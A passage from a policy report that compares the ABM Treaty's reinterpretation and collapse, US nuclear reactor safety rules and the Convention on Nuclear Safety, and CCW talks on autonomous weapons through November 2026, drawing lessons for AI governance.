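Reagan decided on 11 October that the broad reading was "fully justified" but that SDI would stay within the narrow one, according to the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985). Under the narrow reading, engineers could test "subcomponents" in the air or in space, but not anything that could replace a full ABM component. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* record Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger complaining that Delta 181, a space experiment planned as an interception, was "now redesigned to miss".

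The broad reading also had an unclear boundary, because the treaty does not define "other physical principles". Holmes and Weinrod argued that the phrase covered rockets in space that found warheads with infrared sensors and destroyed them by collision. Harbour counted such rockets as interceptor missiles, and even the broad reading banned testing those in space.

Congress limited the practical effect of the dispute by refusing to fund tests that went beyond the narrow reading. Senator Sam Nunn, the narrow reading's chief defender in Congress, and Abraham Sofaer, the State Department lawyer who developed the broad one, each said the secret record supported him. Another senator complained in The New York Review of Books that this had "resolved nothing". In 1988 the Senate attached a condition to a separate treaty on intermediate-range missiles, barring future presidents from reinterpreting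 that treaty in ways that contradicted what officials had told senators. The Clinton administration restored the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty soon after taking office in 1993.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

Article XIII of the treaty set up the **Standing Consultative Commission**, where the two governments could consider compliance, ambiguous situations, changes in strategic conditions and possible amendments. Some proposals for AI treaties include bodies that would revise technical limits. The commission could revise limits only if both governments agreed, because it had no independent judge to break a deadlock.

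The commission did useful work on narrow technical questions. The parties worked out procedures for dismantling surplus equipment. In 1978 they agreed on a fuller meaning for "tested in an ABM mode", which the treaty uses but does not define. The United States had offered examples in 1972, such as firing an interceptor at a target that flies like a long-range missile. In 1985 the commission agreed to restrict the use of air-defence equipment during ABM tests, when a party might secretly gain experience in using it against missiles.

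The commission did not resolve the Krasnoyarsk dispute. The State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313* shows that US delegates were still seeking the radar's removal at the treaty's third five-year review, in 1988. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar broke the treaty and promised to dismantle it. By then Soviet leaders wanted better relations with the United States and had less reason to defend the radar.

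The commission was also not well placed to settle the argument over SDI, which was largely between a US president and Congress. The Federation of American Scientists argued in 1987 that a treaty of unlimited duration needed periodic updating as missile defence technology changed. The commission could already consider amendments, but the Soviet Union wanted to keep SDI within the narrow reading and the Reagan administration wanted room to go beyond it.

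### The 1997 demarcation agreements

The commission's largest revision concerned shorter-range missiles. The treaty limited defences against "strategic" ballistic missiles, those able to reach the other country, but did not define exactly how these differed from missiles used in regional wars. Article VI also barred both parties from giving other defences the ability to stop strategic missiles. US interest in better regional defences grew after Iraq fired dozens of Scud missiles at Israel and at allied forces in Saudi Arabia during the 1991 Gulf War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, US officials wanted to be sure the treaty did not limit these defences. Russia feared that the United States might use them against Russian strategic missiles.

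The two countries signed a compromise in September 1997:

- Regional defences with interceptors slower than 3 km/s were legal, provided nobody tested them against targets faster than 5 km/s or with a range above 3,500 km.
- Defences with faster interceptors had to respect the same limits on test targets and could not have interceptors in space. Each country would decide for itself whether such a defence otherwise complied with the treaty.

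The two limits on targets fit together. If air resistance and the Earth's rotation are ignored, the lowest speed *v* that will carry a missile a distance *d* is given by

*v*² = 2*gR* × *s* / (1 + *s*), where *s* = sin(*d* / 2*R*)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *R* is the Earth's radius and the angle is in radians. A range of 600 km, roughly that of Iraq's longer-range Scuds, requires about 2.4 km/s. A range of 3,500 km requires about 5.2 km/s, and an intercontinental range of 10,000 km requires about 7.2 km/s. The limit was therefore well above the speeds of the missiles that regional defences were meant to stop and well below those of intercontinental missiles.

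These numbers gave engineers a clear rule for slower interceptors. A test target was also a convenient proxy, since the other country could observe its flight more easily than judge what an interceptor might do in a war. But the agreements left the hardest cases, the fast interceptors that Russia worried about most, for each country to judge for itself. They also limited what a defence was tested against rather than what it could hit. Better sensors or software might let an interceptor tested only against 5 km/s targets stop a faster missile, much as better methods can make a fixed limit on AI training compute too loose.

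The agreements never took effect. A 1996 US law barred spending on a demarcation agreement unless it met standards set by Congress or Congress later approved it, as the Heritage Foundation's *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run* explains. President Bill Clinton planned to send the agreements to the Senate once Russia's parliament had approved START II, a 1993 treaty on further cuts in long-range weapons. The parliament approved START II in April 2000, but Clinton never submitted the agreements.

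### The US withdrawal

By then the US government wanted to defend the whole country against a small attack, for example by North Korea. In January 2000 it gave Russia draft amendments that would have allowed a site in Alaska with 100 interceptors, according to NTI, a US organization that works on nuclear security. US officials acknowledged that their planned system would break the treaty without these amendments. Russia did not accept them.

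President George W. Bush, who took office in 2001, preferred to end the treaty. That summer, Pentagon reviewers found that planned tests could violate it, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said the United States would not breach it. Article XV allowed a party to leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests". Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security, because Russia could overcome any new defence. Russia abandoned START II the day after the US withdrawal took effect.

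The ambiguity about future technology had little to do with this outcome. The main planned system used radar to guide rockets launched from silos in Alaska, and the 1972 list included all of these components. Both readings prohibited the system because it would defend the whole country from a place where the treaty allowed no site. The wording mattered more for some other plans, such as an aircraft-mounted laser, which the United States could have tested under the broad reading.

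Changed interests explain much more. In May 1972 the US delegation said that failure to reach a fuller agreement on offensive weapons within five years would be grounds for withdrawal. The next such treaty, SALT II, came only in 1979 and never entered into force, yet the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty for more than two decades after that. The State Department's *Paper Prepared in the National Security Council*, a US policy paper from Reagan's second term, included the aim of keeping the treaty until the government was "ready to make a conscious decision to move beyond it". Bush made that decision when he was more worried about smaller states having long-range missiles than about an arms race with Russia.

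The treaty's strictness was part of the reason the United States left. It banned even a national defence too small to stop a Russian attack, so a president who wanted such a defence had to amend the treaty or withdraw. Clinton proposed amending it, so a higher limit might have kept the United States in for longer, but Bush wanted to develop defences without any negotiated limit.

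## Nuclear reactor safety: design rules, accident probabilities and shared principles

A national regulator can revise its own rules whenever it learns something new, whereas the United States needed a rival's consent to change the ABM Treaty's limits. US officials could therefore start with rough reactor rules in the 1950s, before any commercial power reactor had a serious accident. The rules became much more exact about some dangers than about others, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with a kind of fault that officials had neglected. When governments negotiated an international treaty on reactor safety in the 1990s, they deliberately left out detailed standards.

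### Barriers against accidents nobody had seen

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. A 1957 AEC study calculated that a very large release of radioactivity might kill 3,400 people, but could offer only guesses about the probability of such an accident.

The AEC therefore wrote rules that did not depend on accident probabilities. Its regulators chose a few **design-basis accidents**, severe but imaginable events such as the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, and required every plant to withstand them with a generous margin. The American Nuclear Society article *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes this philosophy as conservative and qualitative. A University of Idaho textbook quotes the regulator's explanation that the early requirements came mainly from experience, test results and expert judgement.

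The regulators also relied on **defence in depth**, placing several independent barriers between the radioactive material and the public. In a typical US plant, ceramic pellets hold the fuel, and metal tubes called cladding enclose the pellets. A steel vessel and its pipes hold the fuel and cooling water, and a concrete containment building surrounds them.

A reactor that has just shut down still produces about 6 per cent of the heat it produces at full power, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying. Without cooling, this heat can melt the core. Designers therefore added backup water supplies, pumps and emergency power, as E&E News' *NRC historian details 'safe enough' reactor debate* explains.

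Defence in depth can protect against a fault that nobody predicted, as long as the fault doesn't break several barriers at once.

### The emergency cooling hearings

In the mid-1960s companies began ordering much larger reactors, and AEC experts realized that a melted core might break through the containment building too. Safety now depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks. In tests on a small model in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, steam forced most of the emergency water out through the broken pipe. The model was too small to show what would happen in a real reactor, but engineers had no large test to confirm their computer predictions.

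The AEC issued interim limits in June 1971 and opened public hearings in January 1972. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, challenged the predictions, and some experts from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they had doubts as well. The hearings ended in July 1973, and the AEC announced stricter limits that December. They were still in force in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (2026). After a loss of cooling water:

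- The cladding must stay at or below 2,200 °F (1,204 °C).
- Oxidation must not consume more than 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness at any point.
- The cladding must not produce more than 1 per cent of the hydrogen it would produce if all of it reacted.
- The core must keep a shape that water can cool.
- The system must keep the core at an "acceptably low" temperature for as long as necessary.

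The temperature, oxidation and hydrogen rules are technical limits, while the requirements for a coolable shape and long-term cooling are closer to outcome rules.

At high temperatures, the zirconium in the cladding reacts with steam. The reaction releases hydrogen and heat and leaves the metal brittle, so the tubes might shatter when cold water reaches them. The AEC lowered its interim limit on cladding temperature, 2,300 °F, after laboratory tests showed that cladding became brittle sooner when it oxidized at higher temperatures.

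The 2,200 °F limit applies to a *calculated* temperature, because no plant owner can test it by breaking the largest pipe of a working reactor. The owner uses a computer model to calculate the temperature for breaks of many sizes, up to the complete severing of that pipe. If an error in the model changes the result by more than 50 °F, the owner must report it within 30 days. The limit is exact, but compliance depends on how well the model represents an accident.

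The number has also been hard to replace. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation from the AEC in 1975, proposed new criteria in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), citing newly discovered ways for cladding to become brittle. Ten years later, the commissioners sent the draft final rule back to their staff (NRC, 2025). A petition described by the NRC would replace the temperature and oxidation limits with a requirement that no more than 1 per cent of fuel rods rupture after a small pipe break, and no more than 10 per cent after a large one.

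### How to estimate the chance of an accident

NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first systematic attempt to calculate how likely reactor accidents were. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work, which examined one plant in Virginia and one in Pennsylvania. The method, now called **probabilistic risk assessment**, has five main steps:

1. List the events that could start an accident, such as a pipe break or a loss of power, and estimate how often each occurs.
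2. Draw an **event tree** for each one, with a branch for every safety system that might work or fail.
3. Draw a **fault tree** for each system, tracing its failure back to pumps, valves, wiring and human errors, for which engineers have records or can make estimates.
4. Multiply the probabilities along each branch, then add up the branches that end in core damage.
5. Estimate how much radioactivity would escape and whom it would harm, given the containment, the weather and the local population.

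Suppose a small pipe break happens once in 1,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year). Two emergency pumps can each supply enough water, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. But a shared cause, such as bad maintenance, might account for one pump failure in ten and disable both pumps together. The chance of losing both is then

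(0.9 × 0.01)² + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011

The crew might also switch the system off by mistake. These invented numbers show how much the answer depends on what the analyst includes:

| Assumption | Chance that emergency cooling fails | Core damage from small breaks |
|---|---|---|
| The pumps fail independently | 1 in 10,000 | Once in 10 million reactor-years |
| One pump failure in ten disables both | About 1 in 900 | Once in about 900,000 reactor-years |
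| The crew also switches the system off one time in 100 | About 1 in 90 | Once in about 90,000 reactor-years |

The estimate changes by a factor of more than 100, though the pumps are the same. An analyst who leaves out a shared cause or a human error can do the arithmetic correctly and still get a probability that is far too low.

Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. The study's executive summary compared the risk to the public from 100 reactors with the risk from meteorites. Critics objected, and the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In September 1978 the group reported that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC then withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate.

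### Three Mile Island

Two months after that withdrawal, on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as designed, but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed.

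The emergency cooling system started correctly, but the operators sharply cut its flow because one instrument indicated too much water in the system. Their training had taught them to avoid this condition but had not prepared them for a leak that could raise the reading while the core was losing water. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and little dangerous radioactivity escaped.

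The emergency cooling rules were supposed to cover small leaks as well as large ones, but regulators and designers had concentrated on the largest pipe break because they assumed that a plant able to survive it could cope with smaller ones. A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny pointed out that a large break develops so quickly that automatic equipment has to deal with it, whereas a small one leaves time for people to intervene and make matters worse.

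The danger was partly known before the accident. Rasmussen's team had found that small breaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than large breaks did, which is why ANS credits the study with identifying weaknesses behind the accident. In September 1977, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there had also reduced the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and they found the fault in about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned his colleagues about the operators' mistake, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

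The hearings had produced a defensible limit on cladding temperature, but they had also focused much expert attention on one type of accident. After 1979 the NRC put much more emphasis on operator training, plants' operating histories, emergency planning and severe accidents that start with small faults. It also used risk assessment more, although the Union of Concerned Scientists later objected that such studies assumed workers made far fewer mistakes than experience showed.

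### The safety goals and the record

In 1986 the NRC set safety goals for nuclear plants. Nuclear power should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and its risk to society should be no greater than that of competing ways to generate electricity. The NRC also said that, for people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of their risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk from all other causes. An American's yearly risk of accidental death was then about 1 in 2,000, so the goal for prompt deaths was about 1 in 2 million.

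Nobody can observe a risk that small directly. The NRC later adopted a benchmark that is easier to calculate, one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. That sounds remote for a single plant, but the world has about 440 power reactors:

10,000 reactor-years ÷ 440 reactors ≈ 23 years

If every reactor just met the benchmark, there would be a core-damage accident somewhere about every 23 years.

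Commercial power plants have had three accidents with major core damage: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so two accidents would be expected at the benchmark rate. If accidents happened at random at that rate, the chance of three or more would be about one in three, so three accidents are weak evidence that the real rate is higher. Fukushima damaged three reactors, so counting each reactor separately gives a total of five. The chance of five or more would be about 5 per cent, but the Fukushima reactors did not fail independently, because one tsunami flooded the backup power for all three. The comparison is also rough because the benchmark was for US plants, and the NRC would not have licensed a reactor like Chernobyl's.

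The record therefore can't show whether today's reactors meet the benchmark. Fukushima does show that a risk estimate is unreliable if it leaves out a possible cause of an accident. The plant had several emergency generators, but a wave higher than its defences disabled nearly all of them at once.

### Rules for new types of reactor

The limit of 2,200 °F applies to water-cooled reactors with zirconium-alloy cladding and is meaningless for a design that uses molten salt as both fuel and coolant. Developers of such reactors had to ask for exemptions from rules that did not fit their designs, so in 2019 Congress ordered the NRC to write a framework for any reactor technology by the end of 2027.

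NRC (2026) announced the result, **Part 53**, on 25 March 2026. It took effect on 29 April as an optional alternative to the older rules. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that Part 53 leaves out the older list of general design criteria and instead requires applicants to work out how their own design could fail and show that it is safe enough. They can't rely on a single safety feature or human action for accidents outside the design basis. Design-basis accidents still have a numerical limit. They must not expose a person at the boundary of the plant's controlled area to more than 25 rem of radiation in two hours, which is about what an average American receives from all sources in 40 years.

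A further final rule from the NRC amends Part 53 so that companies can use earlier government approvals of demonstration reactors in their licence applications.

The NRC also wants to make its older rules more flexible. In July it proposed to remove what its chairman, quoted by NRC (2026), called "rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Accidents would fall into groups according to how often their initial cause is likely to occur:

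| Estimated frequency of the initial cause | Treatment under the 2026 proposal |
|---|---|
| At least once in 10,000 reactor-years | Traditional cautious analysis |
| Between once in 10,000 and once in 1 million reactor-years | Realistic analysis, with attention to uncertainty |
| Less than once in 1 million reactor-years | No analysis, unless another rule requires it |

The NRC estimated in *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) that the final rule would appear in December 2026. A second package followed in September. According to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026), it would tie earthquake requirements more closely to risk and reduce routine reporting.

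The NRC's independent advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, broadly supported the July proposal but worried that it might remove too much. Their *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) points out that the existing rules reflect long experience with water-cooled reactors. New designs with unfamiliar coolants have little operating history, so following those rules might not make them safe. Their accident probabilities are also harder to estimate for the same reason, so the switch from fixed rules to risk estimates is least secure for these designs, although they have the greatest need for it.

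### A treaty of principles

The Chernobyl accident spread radioactive material across Europe, and within five months governments had agreed on two conventions, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping after them. Neither required any country to make its reactors safer. Negotiations on a safety treaty, the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), took until June 1994. The treaty came into force in October 1996 and now has 98 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency.

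The preamble to the Convention on Nuclear Safety commits the parties to the application of fundamental safety principles "rather than of detailed safety standards", although engineers already had many detailed standards. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995), a set of documents sent to the US Senate, explains that the treaty was meant to encourage countries to join early and improve over time. The main worry was older Soviet-designed reactors. Strict standards would have put the countries that had them in breach as soon as they joined, so those countries would probably have stayed out. Countries with better plants also used different designs and wanted to keep control of their own licensing.

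Most of the Convention consists of general obligations to take "appropriate steps". It is more definite about institutions than about engineering, and the negotiators could agree on oversight without agreeing on reactor design. Each country must have a licensing system, forbid anyone to run a plant without a licence, inspect its plants, and separate the regulator from bodies that promote nuclear energy.

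The duties for old plants are weaker. Governments must urgently make all "reasonably practicable" improvements. If a plant still can't reach the necessary safety level, the government "should" carry out plans to close it, and the timing may take account of energy needs and economic effects. The State Department told the Senate that closure was compulsory, which is stronger than the treaty's wording.

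Article 15 requires governments to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) and within limits that each country sets. In 2026 the NRC proposed to replace the ALARA principle in its own rules with requirements it considers clearer and more objective, according to ANS's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC*. ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) notes that countries around the world have adopted the principle. The United States would presumably have to explain to the other parties how a fixed limit satisfies Article 15.

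The Convention has no penalties. Parties that disagree about its meaning must consult each other at a meeting, and no court or inspectorate can rule on the dispute. The parties set their own standards, so a court would have little to judge a country against. Penalties would also have discouraged the countries with the most dangerous reactors from joining, or from reporting their problems honestly if they did join.

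### National reports and peer review

Instead, each government must report to the other parties every three years on how it has carried out its obligations. The other parties send written questions, and then all the parties meet in Vienna to discuss the reports in small groups. General pledges on AI safety often lack a procedural rule like this.

For the meeting in April 2026, governments had to submit reports by September 2025, questions by December and answers by March. All but 79 of the 5,481 questions received an answer, according to the *Summary Report* (Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, 2026). The French regulator ASNR reports in *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) that France alone received more than 240 questions and sent questions to over 80 countries. Each of the seven groups included countries with large nuclear programmes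 and countries with none. The groups identified 22 good practices and 164 challenges, and made 57 suggestions.

Thirteen parties sent no report, 11 did not attend, and 33 asked no questions. The parties acknowledged that this limits the value of the review. None of the thirteen has a nuclear power plant, so the missing reports are a smaller problem for reactor safety than they may seem. China, which has one of the largest reactor fleets, reported late. Iran, which has a power reactor at Bushehr, has never joined.

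### The Swiss amendment and the Vienna Declaration

After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment to make the Convention stricter. It would have required governments to design and build plants with the aim of preventing accidents and, if one happened, avoiding releases that contaminate land outside the plant for a long time. The same aim would have applied to existing plants when owners looked for improvements. Each country would have chosen its own engineering methods to meet that aim.

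A two-thirds majority sent the proposal to a diplomatic conference, which met in February 2015 and could not agree on it. Opponents included the United States and Russia. Applying the proposal's aim to old reactors might have required expensive rebuilding. US officials also argued that ratification would take years, and that an amendment binding only the countries that ratified it would leave the parties with different duties.

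The conference instead adopted the **Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety** by consensus. The declaration is not legally binding. It contains much of the Swiss wording for new plants. It also calls for regular safety assessments of existing plants and for "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements to them.

The European Union had put a similar aim into binding law in July 2014. The EU also applied the aim fully only to new plants and asked for reasonably practicable improvements to old ones. Vague wording therefore does not explain the lack of a binding worldwide rule. EU members already had common institutions and courts, and were more willing to accept the obligation.

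### Whether peer review changed practice

The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires an effective separation between regulating and promoting nuclear power, but from 2001 the agency that inspected Japan's plants belonged to the ministry that promoted them. Other parties to the Convention reviewed Japan's reports four times before the Fukushima accident, but the arrangement stayed in place. Japan did not create an independent regulator until 2012.

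Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia closed eight older Soviet-designed reactors between 2002 and 2009. The European Union had made closure a condition of membership and helped to pay for it, which gave those governments a much stronger reason to act than questions at the Convention's review meetings in Vienna. Armenia had no such offer and still runs an older Soviet-designed reactor, though it has made many safety improvements. In 1995 the State Department described the Convention as a complement to aid programmes, and the effects of the two are hard to separate.

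Peer review probably helps regulators who already want to improve, because they can learn from other countries and use foreign criticism in arguments at home. The official evidence for this comes mostly from the governments under review. In 2026 the parties concluded from their own national reports that they were following the Vienna Declaration's principles. The review groups also applied different standards when deciding what counted as a good practice, despite a checklist meant to make them consistent.

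Ukraine told the 2026 meeting that it could only partly meet its obligations because it had lost control of its Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russia has occupied since 2022. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) blames Russia for preventing Ukraine's regulator from doing its job. Other parties disputed the reporting on the plant, and the delegations spent much of their final discussions on how to describe the situation in a report that all of them, including Russia, had to approve.

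## Talks on military AI: autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

When governments negotiated the Convention on Nuclear Safety, engineers already had detailed standards, which the negotiators could choose to leave out of the treaty. Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons had no such standards to draw on, and it took them twelve years to agree on a description of the weapons. They adopted one in September 2026, but eleven weeks later Russia and the United States still would not agree to negotiate a treaty. By contrast, the US and Chinese presidents agreed in one sentence in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

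### Twelve years of talks

An autonomous weapon, roughly, finds and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. Critics fear that such weapons will kill civilians by mistake and that nobody will be held responsible for the deaths. Governments discuss them under the **Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons** (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It has separate protocols for particular weapons, including one that bans blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

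Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, before the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts. In 2023 the parties told the group to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft known as the rolling text and revised it as states commented.

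The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains several kinds of rule but hardly any technical limits. One provision, close to an outcome rule, prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects can't be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. Another sets a general obligation to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, but the draft gives no figures, so a commander might limit a drone to an hour or to a month. States should also review the legality of new weapons before using them, but each state would do this itself, and the draft provides for no inspections.

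### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Proposed definitions of autonomous weapons have differed widely. The US Defense Department's directive covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Sari (2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so having a second computer approve each target would not make a weapon less autonomous. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses a similarly broad definition.

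An older British definition of an autonomous weapon required a machine able to understand its commander's higher-level intent, which no existing weapon could do. In 2018 China listed five features, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started and that it could learn in ways that exceeded human expectations. China said that year that it supported a ban on using such weapons, but under its definition the ban would have covered hardly anything an army would want to buy.

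Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on the definition. One example is a drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks any it finds, although its crew can call it back. Another is a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor watches.

| Definition | Tank-hunting drone | Ship's missile-defence gun |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Included | Included |
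| ICRC | Included | Included |
| Older British definition | Left out | Left out |
| China, 2018 | Left out, because the crew can stop it | Left out, because the sailor can stop it |
| Expert group, September 2026 | Included | Included if it could also kill people, for example by hitting a crewed aircraft |

The expert group adopted the last of these on 4 September 2026. It describes a combination of weapons and other components "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target with fatal results, without a human operator intervening.

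The reference to loss of life followed a long argument over the word "lethal". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, warned that an instrument limited to lethal systems would leave other autonomous weapons unregulated. It noted that the states defending the word were the ones that considered autonomous weapons necessary for their security.

In den Bosch tried to settle what the definition meant before the group adopted the text. In a United Nations transcript, he explains that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted wording based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. A gun designed to hit missiles would therefore count if it could also kill people. The board that studied atomic energy in 1946 similarly classified activities by what they made physically possible.

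He also distinguished between a category of targets and a specific group. If soldiers tell a drone to look for tanks and the drone decides which objects are tanks, it is still an autonomous weapon. If they choose a particular enemy formation for it to attack, it apparently may not be. In practice the difference could be small, because a formation moves and the drone still has to recognize its vehicles.

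These explanations are in the meeting's public record. The Soviet negotiator's 1971 assurance that the ABM Treaty would cover future components was also recorded, but that record was secret. Even with a public record, a government that later wants a different reading could again argue that only the text counts.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out another ambiguity, in the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the weapon, because the battery can fire without it. The new phrase is looser. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and the nearest weapon may fire. The combination changes from one attack to the next, so it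 may be impossible to list the parts of the weapon in advance. Equipment that is not itself a weapon might then need a legal review. Sari doubts In den Bosch's statement that the new phrase means the same as the old one.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and the ICRC want a treaty to require **meaningful human control** over the use of force. They added "meaningful" because a person can be involved in an attack without controlling it. Suppose one operator supervises ten drones, and each proposes a target every minute. The operator has six seconds to judge each target, and may do little more than press a button to approve each strike.

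People can also exercise control before or after the moment of attack. Engineers can restrict what a weapon will recognize as a target, commanders can choose where and for how long to use it, and a crew can call off the attack. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), from the main campaign for a treaty, adds that users must understand how the system works. A crew that can't predict what a drone will attack has little control over it, even with a stop button.

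Governments disagree about which of these controls should be compulsory. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that needs approval for every attack may then be useless. Missile defences may also have too little time to wait for a person's approval. These cases make it hard to require human approval of every shot, but governments could still limit where an army uses a weapon or how long the weapon searches for targets.

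The United States has long preferred the word "judgment" to "control", and its directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment before launching a weapon, whereas "control" suggests an ability to intervene afterwards. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, Russia and the United States objected in an earlier round to naming human control as a critical issue for discussion.

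By September 2026 they had accepted a text that included both ideas. US and Turkish delegates called its requirement "control and human judgment", a phrase in which "human" no longer clearly applies to "control". The following week, Russia told the other parties that human control was important but that each state should decide its form and methods. Turkey stated for the record that the words created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

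For Turkey, then, the requirement only restates a duty to obey existing law. Supporters of a treaty want human control to be a separate duty, which a state could violate even if no unlawful attack followed. Both sides could adopt the same text because it was not binding and left open whether human control was a separate duty.

### The agreed text and the November conference

In den Bosch called the September text "a monumental result", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But Austria complained that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been lost. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on applying human judgment and control. France listed subjects that were missing or needed more work, including the review of modified weapons and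 limits on a system's ability to change its own mission.

Many governments still considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. In September 2025, 42 countries had said this about an earlier version, and a year later Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch took the same view in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), although it thought the report did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks.

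The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed in the last days of the talks. A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its main parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday, the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal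 was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draw up an instrument by consensus. The parties will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

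### Why some states oppose a treaty

Russia argues that the law of war already applies fully to autonomous weapons and that nobody has given a convincing reason for further restrictions. That law forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that can't distinguish them from soldiers. Russia also says the weapons have large advantages and could reduce harm in war. Supporters of a treaty answer that existing law places duties on states and people rather than machines and may leave gaps in accountability, according to in den Bosch in a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

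Russia's argument that existing law is enough has some merit, since a drone that deliberately attacks civilians is illegal however it chooses its targets. But the law doesn't specify how thoroughly an army must test a drone or how closely a crew must supervise it. And if existing law were enough, Russia would have little reason to oppose a protocol that repeated it. The objection makes more sense if Russia worries that a protocol would add new rules.

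The United States favoured voluntary norms at the November conference. In September its delegate had said that the experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies and when a modified weapon needs a new review. This is a better argument for delay. Armies can update a drone's software every few weeks, and a small change might alter what the drone recognizes as a target, so somebody has to decide which updates in effect create a new weapon. The US delegate proposed more meetings each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions.

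Turkey went further and said that the group's work should neither lead to a binding treaty nor form the basis for one. India wanted the group to continue deliberating and warned against stigmatizing new technology. China called for a "mutually acceptable" mandate but did not say whether that meant negotiations.

### Whether the missing definition was the obstacle

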